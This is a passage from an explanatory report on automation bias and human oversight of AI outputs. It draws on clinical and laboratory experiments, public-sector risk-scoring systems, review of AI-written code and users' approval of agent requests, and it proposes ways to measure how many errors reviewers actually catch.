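If an expert first estimates 40%, the AI system estimates 60% and the expert settles on 50%, the weight on the AI system's advice is 0.5. In the pathology experiment, the AI system's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate. This is not necessarily a bias, because averaging two estimates is reasonable when they are about equally good and were made independently. A high weight is a problem only when the advice is worse than the weight implies.

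### The flight simulator and the mammograms

The psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues published the best-known early experiment in 1999. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes how 80 students tracked a target, followed a map and watched gauges in a simple flight simulator. Half had a computer aid that told them when to act, and the other half worked without one. Skitka told the students with the aid that it could be wrong but that the gauges and other instruments were always right. The researchers had the aid give no instruction on six of 100 events and a wrong instruction on another six.

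| Events | Average correct responses with the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct prompt from the aid | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 with no prompt | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong prompt | 2.1 | About 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed 3%. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. They still did better overall because the aid helped so much on ordinary events. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, the aid would stop improving overall performance once it failed on about one event in five. This measure counts every event equally, so it would be a poor way to judge an aid that helps with routine radio calls but fails to flag engine fires.

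The students estimated that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. Warning people that a system makes mistakes may therefore do little, since these students already overestimated how often the aid was wrong.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today (2000) reported that in one simulation virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although researchers had reminded them that five other indicators of fire were available. The pilots later said that the warning alone would not justify a shutdown. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots also tended to remember cues they expected but that had not been there, so an officer's sincere account of having checked a payslip is weak evidence that the check happened.

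A more recent experiment found larger effects but had no control group working without advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten scans and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

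As Diagnostic Imaging noted, the study did not compare these results with readings done without AI. Some of the 12 scans may have been harder, and correct suggestions probably raised accuracy on the others. The falls of 36 to 60 percentage points therefore measure the difference between good and bad advice, which is larger than the harm of bad advice compared with no advice.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

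A University of Nottingham study published in July 2026 compared readings with and without AI and tested for omission errors. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers judged 60 test cases alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the system failed to mark them. False marks did no measurable harm, and readers correctly cleared more of the healthy scans with such marks when using the system (39%) than when reading alone (21%).

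Eye tracking showed that readers looked slightly less at the cancers the system had missed (0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47). Such a small change seems unlikely to explain the whole fall. Perhaps readers still looked at the tumours but treated the missing mark as a reason to dismiss them. The study was a small pilot, and two-thirds of its cases had cancer, so its exact figures are uncertain.

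Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment with an ordinary office task. In *Bias in the Loop*, they paid 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports. Each person saw ten tables. The researchers measured performance on the last seven, four of which had wrong figures. Participants caught 82% of errors such as confused digits and 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke the definitions in the instructions. Nobody did the task without the AI's figures, so the 31% may mostly reflect how hard the definitions were.

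*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

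The public averaged only 52% in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing between two answers, while the cadets averaged 77%. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice, so part of the raw difference may be justified reliance. The adjusted difference is better evidence that the cadets were less biased, but it does not show that West Point's training was the reason. The two groups also took the test in different years, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

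In a randomised trial in Pakistan, doctors deferred to wrong advice even after training in how to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors with 20 hours of such training diagnosed six written cases. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, but for half of the doctors the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three cases. Diagnostic scores averaged 85% with error-free recommendations and 73% with the altered ones, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower on average.

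Participants could choose whether to consult the model, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% in both groups did. However, the comparison group got good advice instead of none, so the trial has the same limitation as the 2023 mammography test.

Part of what experiments call automation bias may be deference to advice in general, which would also affect an approver reading a validator's report. In an experiment that Roy and colleagues cite, wrong advice made clinicians less accurate whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. The West Point cadets also changed their answers about as often in response to AI advice (6.5%) as to human advice (6.1%).

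### When people reject good advice

Kahn and colleagues classed about 45% of trials in both groups as algorithm aversion, meaning that the advice was correct and the person did not switch to it. This was far more common than following wrong advice, but the 45% figure is probably too high. If 702 people each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in four-ninths of them, there would be about 1,560 trials. That is close to the 1,592 analysed, so the researchers seem to have included people who had nothing to change because their first answer already matched the advice. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have kept their answer out of confidence rather than distrust of the AI system.

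A trial with 50 American doctors gives clearer evidence that people underuse good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of them access to a language model as well as their usual reference sources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with the model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance, and that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors gained little from a model that outscored them, though some may have asked it poor questions rather than rejected good answers.

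A person working with an AI system can do worse than the better of the two alone, either by relying on the system too much or by using it too little. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI system alone. This can happen even when AI improves a person's performance. For example, if an officer is right in 85% of cases alone, a model in 96% and the two together in 93%, the model has made the officer more accurate, but the pair is still less accurate than the model alone.

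According to MIT Sloan, combining people with AI was more likely to succeed when people alone outperformed AI alone. This is probably because someone who is better at a task can often tell when the system is wrong. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and models have improved greatly since. For many tasks, the best reason to keep a human reviewer now is that they can obtain information the model lacks, for instance by phoning an applicant.

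Human review can increase the number of errors if reviewers overturn too many correct decisions. Suppose a lender's model refuses 50,000 loan applications, 2,000 of them wrongly. Loan officers then overturn half of the wrong refusals, but also 3% of the 48,000 correct ones. They correct 1,000 errors and introduce 1,440, so the lender ends up with 2,440 wrong decisions instead of 2,000. An experiment that gives reviewers only wrong advice would miss the errors they introduce, so a good test needs to include correct advice too.

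### What changes the catch rate

Experience usually reduces automation bias. The table compares the 2023 mammography test with *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined brain scans with and without an AI system. The brain scan figures are for cases where the system marked an aneurysm that was not there.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right advice | Wrong advice | Brain scans rated clear: no AI | AI false alarm |
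|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| High | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

The very experienced readers were not swayed by false alarms on brain scans, though each of those percentages rests on only 30 ratings. Missed findings may affect skilled readers differently. Roy and colleagues cite an older study of software that marked possible cancers on mammograms. The software raised the share of cancers found by 1.6 percentage points for the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy tissue, and lowered it by 14.5 points for the six best. An average over all readers would have hidden this difference. If a missing mark stops readers from searching, skilled readers miss more cancers that they would have found on their own.

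Confidence is a less reliable guide. In the pathology experiment, people who were confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI system, but people who were confident while using it relied on it more. An officer who feels sure after reading the model's reasons may be confident because of the model.

*Bias in the Loop* also tested whether the effort of making a correction affects how often people make one. Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer figures than the other half. They missed more errors but also made fewer wrong changes, so their overall accuracy was no lower. At the lender, an officer who must write a justification to change a refusal, but can confirm one with a click, has the same incentive to confirm. Asking for a one-line reason for either decision would remove most of the imbalance.

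Participants who had been sceptical of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures.

Workload has less consistent effects. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, experts under time pressure did not abandon correct judgements more often, but when they did, their errors were larger. Larger errors do more harm when the judgement is a quantity, such as a tumour percentage or a loan amount.

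Explanations help only under certain conditions. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which clinicians were right 61.7% of the time with a systematically biased AI system and 63.9% with explanations added, a difference too small to rule out chance. But *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that explaining the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped doctors notice and correct a language model's errors.

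The results may differ because, in the research that Liu and Gao summarise, explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the answer easier than solving the problem alone. A loan officer can't check an explanation that says only "insufficient income", but can spot an error in seconds if it says "income of $3,000 a year, from the payslip on page nine".

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

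An officer may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, even if their eyesight, skill and effort stay the same. Suppose we could score how suspicious the officer is of each refusal. The scores average 0 for correct refusals and 2 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The officer overturns every refusal that scores above a certain threshold.

If overturning a right refusal is as bad as missing a wrong one, the best threshold is where a file is equally likely to be either. Let p be the share of refusals that are wrong. Setting the two likelihoods equal and taking logarithms gives a threshold of 1 + ½ ln((1 − p)/p), which rises as errors become rarer:

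| Share of refusals that are wrong | Wrong refusals caught | Right refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 72% | 7.7% |
| 4% | 28% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

An officer who caught 72% of errors in a laboratory might therefore catch only 28% at work without becoming lazier or more trusting. The officer would need stronger evidence to overturn a refusal at work, because a mildly suspicious file is much more likely to be fine there.

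Real reviewers may do even worse if they stop checking. Kahn and colleagues quote an earlier review reporting that people consistently made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* also warns that giving radiologists a list with unusually many cancers may unconsciously shift their threshold for raising an alarm.

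The best threshold also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. It falls if the officer can flag a doubtful file for a phone call instead of overturning it, and the lender considers a missed error 20 times as bad as a needless call. At a 4% error rate, the officer would then catch 82% of the wrong refusals and needlessly flag about 14% of the correct ones, or 6,600 files a year. At 20 minutes each, the needless calls would take 2,200 hours a year.

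### Trials of remedies

Research that Liu and Gao summarise found that deciding before seeing the advice reduces over-reliance. It does not eliminate it, since the cadets and the public in the aircraft experiment followed wrong advice even after committing to an answer. That experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it cannot show how much deciding first helped.

If the lender's officers review only refusals, they know what the model decided before they open the file, so hiding the recommendation would work only if the lender mixed in some accepted applications. Reviewing 10,000 of these a year at nine minutes each would take 1,500 hours, though it would also reveal some loans that the lender should not have made.

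**Forced pauses.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses slow, deliberate thinking as a possible way to counter automation bias, but extra time alone may not be enough. Beck and colleagues found almost no direct correlation between time spent on the task and accuracy. After adjusting for other differences, slower participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Participants chose their own pace, so these results don't test a forced pause. Locking the "confirm" button for 20 seconds would add about 280 hours a year to the lender's reviews, and officers could wait out the lock without giving the decision more thought.

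The remedy with the strongest evidence is warning users about specific cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors, all trained in using AI, diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations available. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, together with a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of judgements from three language models from different families. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

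Running three more models costs little compared with a doctor's time. But the lights in effect gave the doctors a second opinion, so the trial does not show that the doctors became more vigilant. If the models all made the same mistake, a green light could make it harder to notice. The benefit would be smaller where only 4% of recommendations are wrong, especially if red lights often appeared next to correct recommendations.

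Seeing errors may not be enough to make people more careful. Beck and colleagues gave some participants three wrong figures at the start and others three correct ones, but there was no meaningful difference in how well the two groups did afterwards. Nobody told the participants which figures were wrong, so they may not have learned that the system was unreliable.

Planting errors in ordinary work and promptly telling reviewers which ones they missed might do better. If the lender added 1,000 invented wrong refusals to its 50,000 real refusals, about 6% of the files would contain an error instead of 4%. Reviewing the invented refusals would take 150 hours. In the threshold calculation above, officers who knew the new rate would catch 35% of the wrong refusals instead of 28%, or about 140 more real ones a year. This estimate, which has not come from a trial, works out to roughly an hour of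 work for each additional catch, much less than if a second officer reread every file.

In the Pakistan trial, 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to automation bias, but without an untrained group the trial cannot show whether the training helped. More encouragingly, the cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still undergoing tests, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Training people to ask how well a system has been tested may be more useful than telling them to be suspicious of it. Experiments on holding reviewers accountable have had mixed results.

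### Whether laboratory tasks exaggerate the problem

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave crowd workers tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. In all four studies without the bias, experts did work that suited their expertise. The studies that found the bias under similar conditions found a much weaker effect.

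This is a good reason not to apply crowd workers' results directly to loan officers. But the experts in the mammography, pathology and diagnosis experiments also followed wrong advice or missed what the AI system missed. It is also unclear whether better incentives would solve the problem. *Bias in the Loop* offered half of its participants a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, which had no meaningful effect, though the bonus was small. The stakes in real decisions are much higher, but they fall mainly on the applicant or patient, and the reviewer may face more trouble for working slowly than for missing an error.

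Experiments with high error rates exaggerate the total harm from automation bias. In the Pakistani trial, half of the recommendations in the altered group were wrong. A fall of 28 percentage points on each flawed case lowers the average by 14 points if half of the cases are flawed. If only 4% are flawed, the average falls by about one point, and most patients or applicants would notice no difference.

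High error rates probably also make each error easier to catch, because participants who keep seeing wrong advice may become suspicious. An officer who has just read 40 sound refusals may check the next one less carefully. Laboratory experiments can therefore overstate how often automation bias changes a decision while understating the share of errors that reviewers miss.

Realistic conditions also make errors harder to study. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no sign that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. This is some evidence against blind copying, but because the trial included no planted errors, it cannot show whether the doctors would have noticed a wrong assessment.

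An experiment with a 30% error rate is still useful for comparing two screen designs, because both groups face the same artificial conditions. But the lender should not use the experiment's catch rate in a release decision. A test during its officers' ordinary work is a better guide, provided the planted errors are about as rare as real ones. If the lender plants 200 errors and the officers catch 60, the catch rate is 30%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points.

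## What reviewers catch in systems already in use

The lender's software logs every refusal that an officer changes, so the lender knows its override rate, which is the share of the model's outputs that reviewers change, rightly or wrongly. Nobody logs the errors that officers miss, so it takes extra work to measure the catch rate, which is the share of actual errors that reviewers detect and correct. Organisations usually have only the override rate.

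### Why the override rate does not reveal the catch rate

Suppose a share e of the model's refusals are wrong. Officers correct a share c of these, which is the catch rate, and mistakenly overturn a share f of the correct refusals. Then:

override rate = ec + (1 − e)f

The first part counts good overrides and the second counts bad ones. Very different values of e, c and f can give the same total, as they do for these two invented lenders, which each refuse 50,000 applications a year:

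| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (e) | 4% | 2% |
| Catch rate (c) | 40% | 80% |
| Wrongful override rate (f) | 1% | 0.98% |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 800 | 800 |
| Correct refusals overturned | 480 | 480 |
| Override rate | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Wrong refusals left standing | 1,200 | 200 |

The two lenders differ in how many errors remain among the 48,720 refusals that officers confirmed. A random sample of 500 of these would contain about 12 errors at Lender A and two at Lender B, and auditing it would take 250 hours at 30 minutes a file. Rechecking the overturned files would not show this difference, because 800 of the 1,280 changes were right at both lenders.

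If auditors at Lender A find 12 errors, they can estimate that officers missed about 1,170 in total and caught about 41%. With so few errors in the sample, the true catch rate could be from about 28% to 57%, so a larger sample would be worth the money for a high-materiality model. The auditors should not see the model's recommendation or the officer's decision, and they need evidence that the officers lacked, such as a call to the applicant's employer. Otherwise they may repeat the officers' mistakes and count them as correct decisions. Complaints can't replace a random sample, because the people who complain may differ from those who don't.

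If the validator has estimated the error rate e, the override rate sets an upper limit on the catch rate c. Officers cannot correct more errors than the number of decisions they change, so c is at most the override rate divided by e. For example, if 4% of refusals are wrong and officers overturn 0.5% of refusals, they catch at most one error in eight. A high override rate doesn't set a lower limit, because every change could be a mistake.

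### Job centres in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups by their supposed chances of finding work. The software scored 24 items, eight from existing records and the rest from an interview. About a third of people were in the lowest group, which lost access to most forms of help. Counsellors could change the result, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors did so in only 0.58% of cases. Nearly half of them (49.3%) had changed a result at least once, so many knew how to override the software but seldom did.

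If the software put even 5% of people in the wrong group, counsellors corrected at most 12% of its errors through that option. Their working conditions make a low figure plausible. Counsellors had an average of 234 unemployed people each in 2014, and interviews that December averaged 5.2 minutes. Counsellors had to justify any change in writing, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* also reports that staff feared trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

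Counsellors could also influence the result by choosing which of the fixed answers best matched what a person had said, which the override rate did not count. The list of obstacles to work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor recorded "too much competition" when the person's problem was having no address. Some made sure that a homeless person ended up in the lowest group whatever the automatic score. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, describe such practices as working around the system without overtly correcting it. A counsellor could use these practices to help someone or to exclude them, and in either case the log would record that the counsellor had agreed with the computer.

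It is also unclear what a correct classification would have been. The ministry had tuned the formula to place about 60% of people in the middle group and 20% in each of the others, so a person's group partly reflected how the government wanted to divide its budget. An auditor could check whether the counsellor had recorded a person's answers accurately, but could not look up the correct group for that person.

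*How Context Matters*, a later article on the same system, argues that research on human oversight has focused too much on the reviewer's mind. It identifies policy, organisation, professionalism and technology as influences on what frontline staff can do. The Polish case supports this, because even a counsellor with no automation bias would have struggled to question a score in five minutes. The government abolished the system after criticism from campaigners and auditors and a ruling by the constitutional court.

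### Police risk scores in Spain

Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a current or former partner will suffer it again. The score affects how much protection she gets, from occasional discreet checks by officers at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest.

Officers can raise the score by hand, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Officials gave about the same figure ten years later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, the web page of an outside audit that began in 2021, also gives about the same figure. The last two sources may be repeating the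 2014 result rather than reporting new measurements. A text in the AI Incident Database adds that officers raise the score less often when they feel overworked. That would be worrying, because a heavy workload does not make the scores more accurate.

The Star also describes a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed. The system had scored 55 of them as at negligible or low risk. This is strong evidence that the system underestimated the danger to many of the women most at risk, but much weaker evidence about the officers who reviewed its scores. The review covered only women who had died, so it left out any woman an officer had protected by raising a low score. Even a careful officer might not have seen the danger in all 55 cases from what the police knew at the time.

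Even the score's error rate is hard to define. Of the women scored as low-risk, 14% reported further harm, compared with 8% of those scored as negligible. A low score can be reasonable even if an attack follows, because low risk is not zero risk. A woman with a high score may escape harm because she received an alarm button, which would make her score look too high. A better test of the officers would have specialists interview a random sample of women with low scores, without seeing the scores, and then compare the specialists' assessments with what the officers did.

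### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault created something close to an experiment. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect should be investigated. In August 2016, the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records about the family. The highest-scoring cases were flagged "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

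The county later discovered that the software had calculated some inputs wrongly, for instance by returning zero when the records contained a different value. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, including a period before the tool existed.

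Staff overrode the mandatory flag, choosing not to investigate, in 34% of all flagged cases and 43% of wrongly flagged ones. They did better when the software had set the score too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. When they investigated these underestimated cases, the county offered the family services more than half the time, compared with 15% for other cases in the same range. The families that staff picked out despite the score therefore probably needed attention.

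Encouragingly, staff changed their decisions in response to the tool's scores while still using other evidence. Before the tool was introduced, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have received a correct mandatory flag, and afterwards they investigated 71%.

The 43% figure overstates how often reviewers recognised a wrong flag. They also overrode many correct flags, so much of the 43% would have occurred even if they couldn't recognise a bad score. The difference of nine percentage points is better evidence that they could tell wrong flags from correct ones, though it is slightly too small because the group of all flagged cases includes the wrongly flagged ones. The recalculated score is also only a better prediction, not proof that a child was or wasn't in danger, and some recalculations used information that changed after the call, such as who the suspected abuser was.

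Staff may never have noticed that a score was wrong. A caller's description of a frightened child could have persuaded them to investigate regardless of the score. They also had the original records, which still contained the correct information, and had learned to do the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff hired later would do as well. The lender has the same problem if it replaces experienced loan officers with people who have only worked with the model. It could have new officers practise on files with no score.

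### Judges and pretrial risk scores

Some American courts give judges a score that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime if released before trial. Supporters expected these scores to cut the number of people in jail sharply. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise research up to 2020, in which some studies found no effect and others found a much smaller fall than expected. A major reason was that judges varied widely in how often they followed the recommendations, unlike the Polish counsellors, who nearly always did.

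Reviewers can override a system often and still do it badly. In a 2019 working paper on bail decisions in Kentucky, Alex Albright found that judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in counties with a larger white population also followed the recommendations more. Both patterns widened the racial gap in detention. A statewide override rate would have hidden them, so an organisation should break its rate down by reviewer and by group.

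Courts can check only some of these decisions afterwards. If a judge releases a defendant scored as high-risk, the court learns whether that person returns. If the judge detains a defendant scored as low-risk, nobody finds out what that person would have done, as with the lender's rejected applicants.

Reviewers may also be better at catching errors in one direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland courts, where people had miscalculated some recommended sentences. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly too lenient, but discounted those that were too harsh. An average catch rate over both kinds of mistake would have hidden this difference.

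### Who reviews code written by AI

Code review currently offers the most detailed records of people checking AI output, because software projects store each proposed change, called a pull request, with its comments and approvals. Reviewing a pull request is both a case review and a small release approval, since the change goes into the product once somebody accepts it.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 changes written by AI agents in fairly popular GitHub projects. They found no recorded review for 61% of the changes. Another 23% had reviews only from other AI systems, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

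These figures do not show that developers neglect AI-written code in particular. In projects where the data included both kinds of change, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of AI-written changes and 30.8% of human-written ones. In the other projects, about 74% of AI-written changes had no recorded review. The 61% therefore depends heavily on which projects researchers include. Duma and colleagues also counted a change as unreviewed if nobody had commented on it, though a maintainer might have read it carefully before approving it.

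People reviewed AI-written and human-written changes differently. About 26% of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. A reviewer can ask an agent to fix a test without having read the code.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counts formal reviews by a person other than the author in the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of changes with no sign of AI use received such a review, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically eight percentage points lower. But by June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the others. Reviewers seem to have become less thorough with all code, perhaps because there was so much more of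 it.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted changes per engineer. The company reached it in about ten months, by which time AI wrote roughly 90% of changes.

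| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a comment written by a reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Changes reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

The total number of changes rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. For every 100 changes before, there were later 310. If the percentages in the table start from the same period, the number of those changes with no human review rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99, while the number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65.

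The share of changes that were reverts, meaning that they undid an earlier change, declined slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is reasonable. It doesn't show that less human review did no harm, because reverts depend on several things besides review. If reviewers catch a share c of faulty changes and developers later notice and undo a share n of the rest, then:

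share reverted = e × (1 − c) × n

Suppose 5% of changes are faulty, reviewers catch 60% of those, and developers later undo half of the rest. The company then reverts 1% of changes. If reviewers catch only 20% and developers undo only a quarter of what gets through, the company still reverts 1%, but twice as many faults enter the product and three times as many stay there. Developers could plausibly undo a smaller share of missed faults when fewer people read the code. Newer AI models may also write fewer faulty changes, in which case review could get much worse without changing the revert rate.

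Developers also repair many faults with a new change instead of a revert. He et al. found that, in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same project than a new feature, but they could not see whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes, and the data cannot show whether those fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code.

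Some faults take longer than two weeks to matter. A security hole may go unnoticed until an attacker uses it, and code that works but is hard to understand mostly harms whoever has to change it a year later. Reverts also include sound code that a company no longer wants. To measure missed faults directly, the company could randomly select 300 accepted changes, half of which had no human review, and pay experienced engineers to look for faults without telling them which changes had been reviewed.

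### What reviewers say about AI-written changes

Developers report reviewing AI-written changes more strictly than human-written ones. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving an AI-written change. If some doubt remained, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. For AI-written changes, they also relied less on tests and more on working through the critical cases themselves.

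The company's records support this only in part. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took 20% longer from first human review to acceptance, but did not go through more rounds of revision. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, cite a larger analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. Both results are consistent with somewhat more careful review, but neither shows that reviewers catch more faults. Survey answers may also describe how people review when they have time.

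Reviewers increasingly use AI. In the interviews and survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand a change or guide their review, and 89% checked whether AI comments on changes they were reviewing were valid. One described either reading the line in question and reaching their own conclusion, or asking follow-up questions. Reading the line is a sensible way to check a warning, but a reviewer who reads only the flagged lines will miss the faults that the AI didn't mention, which are the omission errors of the laboratory experiments.

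*Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study that found policies on AI contributions in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, and 74% of those policies required human involvement. A developer could meet that requirement by understanding every line or by approving the code after ten seconds, so projects should specify what the person has to do.

### Approving an agent's requests

An AI agent working on someone's computer may ask permission before it runs a command, deletes a file or sends a message. Each request is a small case review, and the user is the reviewer. The share of requests that users approve is easy to measure, but it has the same weakness as the override rate.

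Suppose a developer gets 200 requests a day, two of which would cause harm, and refuses ten. The approval rate is 95% whether those ten include both harmful requests or neither. Even a 99% rate could be excellent if the two refused requests were the only harmful ones. A high approval rate therefore does not prove that users click without reading, although it gives them little practice at refusing.

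Refusals are also ambiguous. A user may refuse a safe command because they have changed their mind about the task or want the agent to try a faster method. A user may also approve a doubtful command, watch it run, and stop it a few seconds later, so the log records an approval even though the user was paying attention.

Approval rates leave out everything the agent did without requesting approval. Many tools let users approve a whole category of actions in advance or turn the requests off. If the least careful users do this, they disappear from the statistics, and the approval rate among the remaining users may fall while the total risk rises. Approval rates from two products are also hard to compare, because one may request approval for every file it reads and the other only for deletions.

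Very short approval times can show that a user did not read the request. Nobody can read a 40-line script in half a second, just as Cigna's doctors could not have read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. But a user who takes a minute may have spent it doing something else. A company that wants to rely on these approvals as a safeguard should insert some harmful-looking requests that the system will not carry out, and count how many its staff approve. It should also examine a random sample of actions that users approved in advance, since those get no review when they happen.

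Fewer requests might also lead to better decisions. Of the developer's 200 daily requests, 180 cannot change anything outside a test folder. If the software allowed those automatically, the developer could spend ten times as long on each of the other 20. This only works if the software sorts the requests correctly, so a validator should test the sorting before the tool goes into use.

### Why field and laboratory results differ

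Laboratory experiments can measure the share of errors that people catch because researchers know which answers are wrong. Most of the field studies instead measure how often people agree with a system. A radiologist's failure to spot most unmarked tumours shows that a person missed errors, but a 95% acceptance rate among Spanish police officers does not, even though both may look like automation bias.

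The Allegheny study is the field study closest to an experiment, and its staff appear to do better than many laboratory participants. Part of the difference may come from how the cases were selected. De-Arteaga and colleagues left out calls that the law required the county to investigate, calls about families already under investigation, and calls with no score. Staff had no real choice in the first two groups, so excluding those calls was the right way to study their judgement, but the results apply only to the calls that remained. Experimenters also select cases, usually ones that a careful participant could get right from the material provided. Real work includes errors that nobody could detect from the file, and these lower the catch rate through no fault of the reviewer.

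How easily researchers can assess reviewers also depends on the kind of judgement. When a payslip is misread, an officer can look up the correct value, so missing the error is a clear mistake. But even someone with every available record cannot be certain whether a child will be in danger next year. A reviewer can disagree with a good forecast and be right by luck, so researchers need many cases to tell skill from luck.

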